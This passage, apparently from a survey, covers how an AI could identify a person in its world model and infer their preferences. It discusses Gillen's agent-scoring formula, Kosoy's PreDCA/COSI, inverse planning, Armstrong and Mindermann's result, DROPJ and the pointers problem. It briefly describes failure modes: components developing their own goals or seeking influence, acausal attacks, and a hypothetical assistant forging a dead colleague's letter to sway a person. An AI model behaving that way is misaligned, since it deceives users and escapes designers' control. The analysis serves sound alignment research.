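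The formula does much worse with mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose there are 100 kinds of morning and the person wrongly makes tea on ten of them, all Mondays. Treating the Monday tea as something the person wants raises the intelligence score by about 44 bits, and adding "except on Mondays" to the goal's description takes far fewer than 44 bits, so the formula assigns the person a preference for tea on Mondays. An extreme case is the rule "do exactly what this brain would do", which has a large but fixed length, while its score grows with every choice the person makes. Given enough choices, the formula favors this rule over any goal that the person pursues imperfectly.

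Gillen and colleagues expect to set the balance between the formula's two terms by experimenting on simple agents. They would also make very high intelligence scores count against a hypothesis, because people are not perfect. So far they have run the process only on a toy example with very few policies, goals and worlds. When a commenter objected that simplicity alone cannot separate what people want from how they choose, the reply was that assuming intelligence as well makes it possible to separate them.

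The formula also assigns goals to many things that are not people. Gillen and colleagues mention chess programs, evolution and thermometers, which may score higher than a human and have simpler goals. The coffee machine would probably score high too, because few random rules for opening valves and heating water would fill a cup so dependably. The recogniser has to reject all of these, along with any malign agents that the world model happens to simulate.

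An even more basic problem is that the Agentometer needs a list of candidates to score, and nobody knows how to list the computations inside a neural network. Gillen and colleagues say it is unclear "even in principle" how to do this. They suggest searching through parts of the network, or through pairs of regions in the space of its internal activity, but say neither search would be practical as it stands. Research on natural abstractions, concepts that many different learners are expected to form, might narrow the search.

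One commenter doubted that the mathematics was worth the trouble, arguing that anybody who understood networks well enough to build an Agentometer could watch what became active when the AI was thinking about its operator and read the preferences there. The reply was that the formula requires less understanding, because it scores a computation by what it achieves, whatever its internal structure. It should therefore still work if a very advanced AI represented people in a form that no human would recognise. This seems right, but the formula still needs the list.

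Another commenter questioned whether the best-scoring model of a person is the right one for an AI to serve, since people have views about how others should understand them. The model that best predicts the coffee drinker might describe a caffeine habit with a simple goal, while the person sees themselves as trying to cut down. The commenter wanted the preferences an AI infers to feed back into its choice of model, so that it would come to understand people as they want to be understood. Gillen and colleagues liked the idea, but neither they nor the commenter had a formal version of it.

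Gillen and colleagues also worry that parts of the system may develop their own goals. Designers would probably have to train shortcuts into the action selector and the Agentometer to make them fast enough, and one of these shortcuts could become an optimiser with a different goal. The world model has to represent agents to predict them, so it may contain some that try to gain influence. It could also become optimised for something other than accuracy while still predicting well in training. They propose limiting the computing power of the learned parts and running the Agentometer on the AI's model of itself. Limiting the world model's computing power isn't realistic, because the design depends on that model being very capable. Gillen and colleagues say they have not thought the self-inspection through.

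Working on the proposal made its authors less confident in it. Gillen had thought misaligned components were a side issue for systems of this type, but came to see them as the main problem. One co-author decided that the assumed architecture was unlikely to lead to human-level AI, and that powerful search was more likely to emerge inside a network trained as a single piece. The other still thought separate modules might make alignment easier, though by less than he had hoped, and wanted more experiments to test whether the definitions also apply to neural networks.

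### Starting from the AI's own causes

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), which Gillen and colleagues simplified, uses precursor detection as an extra way to pick out the user. A *precursor* is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.

In theory, PreDCA can also supply the missing list of computations. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes an agent with beliefs about both the physical world and the results of computations. A program is running in the world if the world would look different had the program given a different output. If the program that chooses this person's drink had returned "tea" instead of "coffee", the cup would hold tea, so that program is running in the kitchen. Their *bridge transform* does this calculation for all programs at once, but it needs the agent's beliefs in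 an exact mathematical form, which an ordinary neural network does not supply.

In PreDCA, the AI scores the programs it finds for intelligence and simplicity of goal, much as in Gillen and colleagues' version, and keeps only the precursors. These include the person who pressed the start button, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable and distant aliens who could have invaded. Of the non-human agents on Gillen and colleagues' list, the rule would exclude most chess programs but not evolution. PreDCA therefore still needs a recogniser to pick out the humans, though from fewer candidates. The AI could keep only agents whose actions affect it very quickly, perhaps because they are in the same room, and compare those that remain with a rough model of a human drawn from cognitive science.

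The rule works well when an AI's user is also the person who switched it on. In the office, the clearest precursor is the technician who installed the assistant. The coffee drinker counts as a precursor only because they could have objected or unplugged the assistant.

In the assistance step, the AI infers the user's utility function from what the user did before the AI existed. It cannot improve its score by manipulating the user, because nothing it does can change that evidence. For the same reason, the AI may keep bringing coffee to a person who gives up caffeine after it arrives, unless their earlier wishes already allowed for a change of mind.

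An AI that favours simple hypotheses might also conclude that it is living in a simulation, if a simulated world is simpler to describe than the real one. It would then treat whoever ran the simulation as its precursor and serve them. Kosoy calls this an *acausal attack*, since the hypothesis can cause harm even if the attacker doesn't exist. She hopes that better classification will exclude such attackers, but concedes that this part of the protocol is complicated. She considers the rest learnable because she thinks "agent" and "values" are natural concepts.

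Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), and later Computational Superimitation, or COSI. A *superimitator* takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better than that agent does. She claims that no competing approach explains how to keep an AI's components from developing other aims. In her design, the goal follows strictly from the world model, so a rogue component could redirect the AI only by getting it to believe something false. That argument depends on building the AI to her specification, and in 2023 she still described the protocol as informal.

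Kosoy later proposed a tentative replacement for the intelligence measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). ADAM scores a policy by how well it serves some goal under some set of expectations, and subtracts points if the goal and expectations are complicated. A policy cannot score more than roughly the number of bits needed to describe it, so the rule "do exactly what this brain would do" gains almost nothing. A commenter on Kosoy's agenda pointed out that a short program that searches exhaustively for the best action may be a formidable agent, yet it would score low because it is short. Kosoy agreed and called the current version a toy model. A realistic version would also count the computing time a program needs.

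She also conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent determines its utility function almost completely. Readers found counterexamples, and she accepted that the conjecture as stated is false. For instance, if an agent never takes a certain action, setting the utility of everything that follows that action to zero leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Other versions may still be true, but Kosoy herself describes a difficulty that would remain even then. The method presumably recovers a goal accurately only from an agent that already pursues it almost perfectly, and such an agent has no use for a superimitator. With an ordinary person, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out whatever the AI gains by being more capable. She suggests giving the imitator much more computing power than the agent it imitates, which makes it better at pursuing the goal but does not correct a wrongly inferred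 goal.

*Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding application by Kosoy, describes superimitation as "one candidate approach" within a wider mathematical theory of agents. Her group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, consisted of her and Alexander Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. Its main topics were how learners exploit regular structure in the world, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact. The application sought money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing on the site where it was posted. Kosoy hopes eventually to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a descendant of it, but only after developing much more theory and studying scaled-down models.

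## Inferring what a person wants from what they do and say

Once the assistant has found the person in its world model, it has to work out what they want from their choices and remarks.

### Working back from a choice

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed inverse planning as a theory of how people understand one another. Their participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes and judged where each one was heading. An inverse planning model, which worked backwards from movements to goals, predicted these judgments well.

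The observer starts by listing what the person might want and believe. For each combination, it works out how such a person would probably act, and it then uses Bayes' rule to compare these predictions with what the person did. To predict actions it needs a rule that connects them to wants. People don't always pick their favourite, so the usual rule makes better options more likely but not certain:

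$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \times \text{value of option})}{\sum_{\text{all options}} \exp(\beta \times \text{value})}$$

The number β sets how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never choose a worse option. Researchers call this model of choice *noisy rationality* or *Boltzmann rationality*.

Suppose the person's favourite drink is worth 2 to them, the other drink 1 and no drink 0. Let β be 2, and let the assistant start with even odds between "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee". Each morning the person either makes tea or goes to the coffee machine. If they know that the machine works, a tea lover makes tea with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88, and a coffee lover with probability 0.12. After seeing the person make tea once, the assistant should be 88% sure that they prefer tea.

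Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the person believes the machine is broken. Somebody who believes this expects to get nothing from it, so a tea lover makes tea with probability 0.98 and a coffee lover with probability 0.88. The assistant has to average over both beliefs:

$$P(\text{prefers tea} \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{0.5(0.88) + 0.5(0.98)}{0.5(0.88) + 0.5(0.98) + 0.5(0.12) + 0.5(0.88)} \approx 0.65$$

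If the person makes tea again the next day and still believes the same thing about the machine, the figure rises only to 69%.

| What the person likes and believes | Chance of making tea twice | Probability after two teas |
|---|---|---|
| Likes tea, thinks the machine works | 0.78 | 31% |
| Likes tea, thinks it is broken | 0.96 | 38% |
| Likes coffee, thinks it works | 0.01 | under 1% |
| Likes coffee, thinks it is broken | 0.78 | 31% |

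The two cups almost rule out the possibility that the person loves coffee and thinks the machine works. They barely help distinguish the other three possibilities, and a third cup would not help much more.

The assistant can find out faster which drink the person prefers by asking whether they think the machine works. If they say they used it an hour ago, the two teas make it 98% likely that they prefer tea. If they say it has been broken since Monday, that probability is only 55%. Alternatively, once the machine is repaired, the assistant can take down the notice and make sure the person knows the machine works. If they then have coffee, the probability that they prefer coffee rises to 77%. If they have a third tea, the probability that they prefer tea rises to 94%.

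The assistant could also ask which drink they like and treat the answer as another piece of behaviour with its own error rate. If people answer such questions truthfully 95% of the time, the answer "coffee" after two teas means there is about a 90% chance that the person prefers coffee. If people often name whatever is easiest to supply, the assistant should trust the answer less.

All of this relies on the assistant having the right causal model of the notice and a list of possible wishes and beliefs that includes the true ones. It also relies on β being positive.

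### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

A person with a β of −2 picks worse options more often than better ones. If they love coffee and the machine works, they make tea with probability e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴), which is 0.88 again. Taking down the notice doesn't let the assistant distinguish this person from a tea lover who usually picks the option they prefer.

The assistant might still identify the perverse person when they believe the machine is broken, because someone who picks badly would then go to the machine and get nothing. But this clue also disappears if the perverse person values tea at −2, coffee at −1 and no drink at 0. They still prefer coffee to tea, but β times the value of each option is now the same as for the sensible tea lover. The two will therefore act alike in every situation, although the perverse person would be happiest if the assistant brought nothing.

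Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They model a person as a *reward function* R, which specifies what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even if an observer already knows the person's whole policy π, any pair of p and R for which p(R) = π explains the behaviour perfectly.

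For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards. It implies that, whatever a machine then does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever several theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length, as Gillen and colleagues do. Applying the planner to the reward in a correct pair gives π, so no correct pair can be much simpler than π itself. But a short program can build some absurd pairs from π, so those pairs are about as simple as any correct pair can be.

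| Planner | Reward function | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The person wants nothing and makes drinks out of habit. |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | The person wants to make tea on exactly the occasions when they make it. |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | The person hates everything they do and always does it. |

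A program can also negate both the true planner and the true reward function. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits to the description, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. An accurate planner would have to describe each human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to take a view on which behaviour is irrational, and people disagree about that across cultures and even with their own earlier answers. The argument about simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is a single symbol. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages,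 a term they don't define exactly. The tie in complexity between a wish and its opposite needs much weaker assumptions than the conjecture, and it would be enough to make an assistant useless.

### What closes the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they choose that it cannot get from observation alone. They accept that existing methods can work well on well-specified problems, but researchers still have to decide which assumptions to make.

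The obvious one is that β is positive, which excludes the perverse coffee lover. But it does not exclude the person who wants to make tea on exactly the occasions when they make it, because that person is perfectly rational. The more rational the assistant takes people to be, the better this absurd explanation fits. To exclude it, designers also have to limit the wants that the assistant considers possible. For example, they might have it assume that the person cares about the drink in the cup and has the same tastes every day. The assistant would then misread somebody who really likes tea on Mondays, which is the opposite of the mistake in Gillen and colleagues' formula.

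Designers can also build particular human weaknesses into the model of a person. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier methods that infer a person's preferences together with their short-sightedness, or their habit of overvaluing immediate rewards. These methods assume that the designers have listed the right biases. Another method starts from noisy rationality and learns from examples how people depart from it, assuming that they don't depart too far. A more ambitious idea is that biases are sensible shortcuts for a limited brain in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not.

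Another reply is that people can say what they want. This works if the assistant may assume that people mostly mean what they say. Without that assumption, the theorem still applies, because speech is also behaviour, and the perverse coffee lover would ask for tea. The assumption seems safe when someone is choosing a drink, but less safe when people describe their own values and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported, and research showing that people overlook their own biases.

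People also successfully work out what others want every day, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share normative assumptions, which could be built into a machine using psychology or a large collection of human judgments. This approach would rely on those judgments being right, yet one study they cite found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour. Data on brain activity would fall outside the theorem, which concerns only behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide which activity counts as wanting.

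The theorem therefore rules out a machine that discovers human values from observation without any assumptions. It is a much smaller problem for designers who can state their assumptions. Few people would object to assuming a positive β, but detailed assumptions about when and how people make mistakes are harder to justify.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Even with a correct rule for how people choose, behaviour may leave several reward functions in play, and theorists call this *partial identifiability*. If the person makes tea on 88% of mornings when the machine works, the noisy-choice rule fixes only one quantity:

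$$\beta \times (\text{value of tea} - \text{value of coffee}) = 2$$

The person could have a β of 2 and like tea better by 1, or a β of 1 and like it better by 2. This ambiguity is harmless if the assistant only has to rank the drinks, but it matters if the assistant has to decide whether a better tea is worth a longer walk to the shop. Some other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen the person in enough different environments, but the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe does not.

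*Misspecification* means that the assumed rule is wrong. Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), worked out how far real behaviour can depart from the standard rules before the inferred preferences become faulty. Under the noisy-choice rule, an observer who only needs to know which actions are best can use the wrong value of β, as long as β is positive. But their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild misspecification, including that of a parameter such as how much people discount the future, can cause very large errors.

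In the kitchen example, a small error about what a person believes can badly mislead the assistant about what they prefer. Suppose a coffee lover wrongly believes that the machine is broken and makes tea ten mornings in a row, which has probability 0.28 given that belief. An assistant that assumes they know the machine works will multiply the odds that they prefer tea by e², or about 7.4, every morning. After ten mornings, it will put those odds at about 485 million to one. More observation has made the assistant more confident in a wrong answer, and asking the person once about the machine would have been more useful than watching them for all ten mornings.

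### Predicting choices in a new situation

An observer who can't identify someone's preferences might still be able to predict what they will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far this is possible for an AI agent under generous assumptions. The agent always chooses what is best according to its world model, and the observer can see how well each decision turns out by the agent's own standard. The agent is also *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has seen it act. The observer doesn't know the rest of the agent's world model.

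In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how often each one works and how the results correlate with the patient's blood pressure. Somebody then proposes to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original data, 40% of patients were already at that level. Treatment A worked for all of them, and treatment B worked for half.

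The observer can't rule out either choice, because the new patients include people whose blood pressure would naturally have been different, and the data don't show what the AI expects to happen to them once the drug has changed it. In the worst case for A, the AI expects A to fail and B to succeed for all of these people, who make up 60% of the total. A would then work for 40% of patients and B for 80% (the original 20% plus the 60%). In the best case for A, it expects the reverse, and the figures are 100% and 20%. The AI's expected advantage for A could therefore be anywhere from −0.4, which favors B, to 0.8, which favors A.

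Bellot and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be derived from the same evidence. The observer can make a firm prediction only if the new situation was common in the old data. With the same success rates, the AI would certainly prefer A if more than two-thirds of the original patients had been at the relevant blood pressure. If the AI is told that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can infer nothing about its next choice from its past behaviour.

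Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range, as Richens and Everitt's theorem would suggest. Weaker assumptions widen it. If the agent's beliefs about its original environment may be slightly off, the range in the medical example grows to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the agent has adopted its own notion of health, which matches the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. With no known link between the agent's goal and the official measure, the observer learns nothing about what the agent will do.

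Bellot and colleagues also show that an agent's behaviour can never establish whether the agent considers its decisions fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any behaviour is compatible with a world model in which the agent believes it is being fair.

The theorems of Bellot and colleagues are about AI systems, and they assume the observer can see how well each decision turned out by the agent's own standard. Nobody can see that for a person, so inferring human preferences is harder in this respect. An assistant that has watched the kitchen for a year may still have little idea what the person will choose when the office moves to a building with a different machine.

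### Wanting one thing for the sake of another

People also care about many things they never get a chance to choose. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, calls this the *value generalization problem*. His example is that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. As AI systems become able to bring about more outcomes, they will need to predict more preferences that nobody has shown.

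De Font-Reaulx argues that this is easier than it looks, because people want most things for the sake of others. Somebody who gets a flu vaccination probably values being vaccinated because they want to avoid flu. An observer can reason in either direction, from the vaccination to the wish to avoid flu, or from that wish and a belief that vaccines work to a likely visit to the clinic. He writes the value of an outcome o as what it is worth in itself, r(o), plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value:

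$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Each Impact term is the expected value of what happens to x_i if o occurs, minus its expected value if o does not occur.

Suppose the person values the taste of coffee at 1 and being alert in the morning meeting at 2. They think they have an 80% chance of being alert with coffee and a 30% chance without it. The extra alertness they expect from coffee is then worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1, so coffee is worth 2 altogether. If they like the taste of decaf just as much but don't expect it to make them more alert, the assistant can predict that decaf is worth only 1 to them, the same as tea. An assistant that had recorded "coffee is worth 2" without the reason might have ordered decaf as a substitute.

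De Font-Reaulx argues that the usual methods lose this information. A utility function can express how much somebody values being vaccinated, but not that they value it because of the flu. He proposes representing each person's values as a network of expected causes and effects, like the causal models an agent learns about the rest of the world.

His paper is an argument with no experiments, and the claim that it refutes the complexity of human values is too strong. The network explains how some values follow from others, but the assistant still has to learn which things the person values for their own sake and what the person believes leads to what. An error about either would spread through the network. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity also remains, because reversing the sign of every value in the network and of the planner would produce the same behaviour. The proposal is more useful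 for extending a good initial estimate than for obtaining one. It also leaves open what an AI should do about wishes that rest on false beliefs, which is part of the wider question of whether preferences are the right target.

### Learning what values mean and how much they count

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method that is also meant to find the reasons behind choices. It starts with a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability, and learns what each one means in practice. Experts compare pairs of examples by how well each serves a single value, and a neural network learns a score that explains the comparisons. The method then uses an individual's choices to estimate how much weight that individual gives to each value.

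For example, a short route through a city centre might score −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4. They take the motorway, even though they care more about efficiency and the city route is quicker. Somebody who saw only this choice might conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability.

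Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In a firefighting simulation with 1,200 possible states, agents balanced professional practice against saving as many people as possible. The team trained the scores on 10,000 comparisons for each value. The learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones, and the learned preferences agreed with the true ones on more than 99% of random pairs of examples.

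In the other simulation, agents chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to fuel use, comfort and travel time. The learned agents took exactly the same routes as the originals, apart from ties, but the weights were sometimes wrong. In the worst case for predicting preferences, the results were as follows:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
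| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver cared nothing about fuel, but the method concluded that they cared somewhat, even though the experiment used the correct rule for how agents choose. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights led to the same routes, a problem called partial identifiability. The learned preferences still agreed with the true ones on 95% of random pairs of trips. A new road that was fast but used more fuel could expose the error. Even without such a road, an assistant that explained the driver's motives to someone else would give a false account.

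The conditions were also much easier than real life. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the method each agent's complete policy instead of a limited sample of trips. They assumed that everyone understands the named values the same way, adds them up with fixed weights, and considers other needs only to break ties. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results extend to real data, and that people may weigh values differently in different places, for example caring more about sustainability in a crowded neighbourhood.

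### Asking for reasons as well as preferences

An AI can resolve some of this ambiguity by asking people for their reasons. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes DROPJ, a system that does this in a car-racing game. Of the methods here, DROPJ comes closest to the full sequence of learning a world model, learning preferences and then acting on them, although its world model covers the road and not the person.

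DROPJ first learns a simulator from 600 recorded drives that contain no scores. A person then drives inside the simulator for about five minutes, including some deliberately bad driving. The system shows the person pairs of short clips from these drives and asks whether each is safe. If the person says both are safe, it also asks which one they prefer. It uses the answers to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores driving. To drive in the real game, it tries many sequences of steering, acceleration and braking in its simulator, carries out the first few actions of the best one, then plans again.

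The reward model uses the noisy-choice rule with β set to 1, so the difference between two clips' scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one of them. If one clip is unsafe, the system trains the model to predict a preference for the safe clip with probability 1. If both are safe, it uses a probability of 0.75. A score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, gives a probability of 0.75, but no finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the scores of safe and unsafe clips apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a proof that the reward model will prioritise safety. It shows that training pushes the scores apart more strongly when one clip is unsafe, but it does not guarantee how the car will behave.

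The car drove more carefully when trained with DROPJ, which asks for reasons as well as preferences. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested each trained model in ten drives and compared DROPJ with two versions that asked only for preferences. The DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than either of the others (p = 0.0036 and p = 0.0215). It also covered less ground than the car trained with ties allowed, where people could call two clips equal (p = 0.0058), because it slowed down for corners. Giving reasons added little work, as the person answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes, compared with about 62 minutes for the version that allowed ties.

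Having a person drive in the simulator also saved time. ReQueST, an earlier method, generates its own informative clips, and the person had to wait about four hours for the clips used for its best model. The clips from five minutes of human driving led to somewhat better performance, although the evidence for the improvement was weak (p = 0.06). A conventional reinforcement learning system that received the game's true score did better than all of these methods, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning, whereas DROPJ learned in the simulator, where mistakes did no harm.

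DROPJ depends heavily on correct answers about safety. When Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car still stayed almost entirely on the road. When they corrupted answers about unsafe clips, its driving held up to some extent with errors in up to 10% of them, but failed above 15%. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only 2% of the safety-related pairs that both answered, but on 23% of the pairs in which both clips were safe. They both skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, partly because the simulator had produced images that made no sense. People may disagree about safety much more often when it is harder to judge than whether a car is on the grass.

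A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the designers chose how much weight to give each danger. When they gave less weight to avoiding other cars, the car unexpectedly hit more potholes too, because collisions pushed it into them. The weights are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since the person's answers only identify the dangers.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed the appearance of the game after training. The car still drove well when they changed the colour of only the road or only the grass, but it did much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with where the car should be and green with what it should avoid. Those associations would have given the same answers as the person's judgements about safety on every training clip.

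## Matching a person's concepts to the machine's

The person who trained Kazantzidis and colleagues' racing car was thinking of roads and grass, but the car's reward model had probably learned to distinguish the colours grey and green.

An assistant can have the same trouble with a wish it has inferred correctly. Suppose the person wants "a decent coffee", and the assistant's model describes drinks by temperature, caffeine and acidity. To pursue the wish, the assistant needs a way to determine which combinations of those quantities count as decent coffee. Friendship, health and a fair deal are harder, because nobody can list the measurements that make them up. The assistant might predict perfectly when the person will call a deal fair, yet the only thing in its model that it could aim for might be the person saying the deal is fair.

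### Wishes about things nobody can observe

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, traces this difficulty to the inputs of people's values. A person sees a friend's smile but cares about the friend's happiness, which is a latent variable in the person's world model. They also care about the friend's actual happiness, not their own estimate of it. Wentworth gives the example of hoping that somebody who went missing ten years ago has a happy life. Whoever hopes this may never find out, and a comforting lie would not fulfill that hope.

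A person's latent variables belong to their model of the world, which may be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, but nothing in the world corresponds to their concept of a ghost. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, a person's latent variables refer to, and to express this in a form that an AI could use as a goal.

Suppose the person in the kitchen makes coffee in an old pot that belonged to Ruth, a colleague who died last year. They believe that Ruth still exists somewhere and is pleased when they use it. The assistant's model includes Ruth's life and her opinions about coffee, but not a Ruth who still exists and could be pleased. Coffee from the pot is worth 1 to the person, coffee from a new machine is worth 1.5, and Ruth being pleased is worth 2. They think she has a 90% chance of being pleased if they keep the pot and a 20% chance if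 they replace it. They therefore value keeping the pot at 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 and replacing it at 1.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.9, so they keep it. The assistant's choice depends on how it translates "Ruth is pleased".

| Translation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because no variable matches | Replaces the pot, since 1.5 is more than 1 |
| The person's belief that Ruth is pleased | Replaces the pot and forges an old letter in which Ruth asks for a new machine |
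| What Ruth would have wanted | Keeps the pot, unless she used to complain about it |
| The person's loyalty to Ruth | Keeps the pot and offers to mend the handle |

The forged letter scores 3.5 if the person believes it completely, more than any honest option. The last two translations are more sensible, but only the person can decide between them, and that person may never have thought about the choice. A general rule for translating concepts would settle it without their input.

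Asking people to judge outcomes does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but people notice only when a picture happens to show the graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its proposed actions, but they would have to predict the consequences using a world model that may be inaccurate and may not include the action at all. For example, someone who lived before modern science could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

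Watching behaviour doesn't help much either, because even a perfectly rational person's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers they cannot affect. Gillen and colleagues' formula searches for goals among functions of the AI's own hidden states, so it can find a wish only if those states can express it. The person's wishes may therefore be undefined in the AI's own model, but if the AI plans with the person's model instead, it will make the person's mistakes about the world.

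### When a machine replaces its own model

The same problem can arise within a single agent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its *ontology*, the set of things its world model contains. If the agent adopts a better model, that model may not contain the things the goal refers to. For example, designers might tell an agent that uses a classical model of physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. A quantum model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so the agent can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

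Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its inputs may tamper with them.

He proposes translating the goal instead. His method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table T^x gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and a map ψ in the other direction. Either map may spread one state over several. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, a good pair satisfies

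$$T_1^x \approx \psi\,T_0^x\,\varphi \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\,\varphi$$

and the same conditions with the models exchanged. In words, the agent can translate a new state into old terms, let the old model predict what an action will do, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts. A search program adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it maps to.

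de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

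The map's result is less obvious for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end. By de Blanc's figures, the new fourth position would be worth 1 and the new middle position 0.496. If the fourth position were blocked, the agent would settle for the middle, which it would value about half as much. Perhaps its designers would agree with that valuation, but the map was chosen to preserve predictions, without their input.

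This is a serious limitation for human wishes. Suppose the old model has two hidden states that behave identically, such as a stranger who is content and one who hides their misery perfectly. If swapping the two states leaves the model unchanged, a map that swaps them scores as well as one that does not. The method could then turn a wish for the stranger's contentment into a wish for their misery. De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the models' structure, but here the structure does not distinguish contentment from hidden misery, which is the difference the person cares about.

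de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same. He hoped to open the subject for others, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Applying his method to the coffee drinker would be harder still, because designers can read the old model of an agent they built, but nobody can write out the tables in a person's head.

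### The case for shared concepts

Translation would be much easier if the machine already had the person's concepts. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) argues that this is likely. It starts with an imaginary simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, since it can predict whatever they do. But nobody could make those values a goal without the *embedding*, the rule for identifying them in the model.

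A simulation of every molecule in a forest does not show which molecules make up a tree. Yet in several kinds of neural network trained only to model data, researchers have found a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees.

Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a *natural abstraction*, a summary of the information about a thing that matters for predicting distant things. The exact position of each cell in a tree has no predictable effect on anything far away, because noise wipes out the signal. The tree's species and height do, and knowing about one tree helps predict others. A learner with limited capacity will keep the summary and discard the rest. The molecular simulation lacks the concept only because it has the capacity to keep everything.

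Wentworth adds an argument from language in an AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Children learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are astronomically many ways to divide images into apples and everything else. They must already have a short list of things the word could mean.

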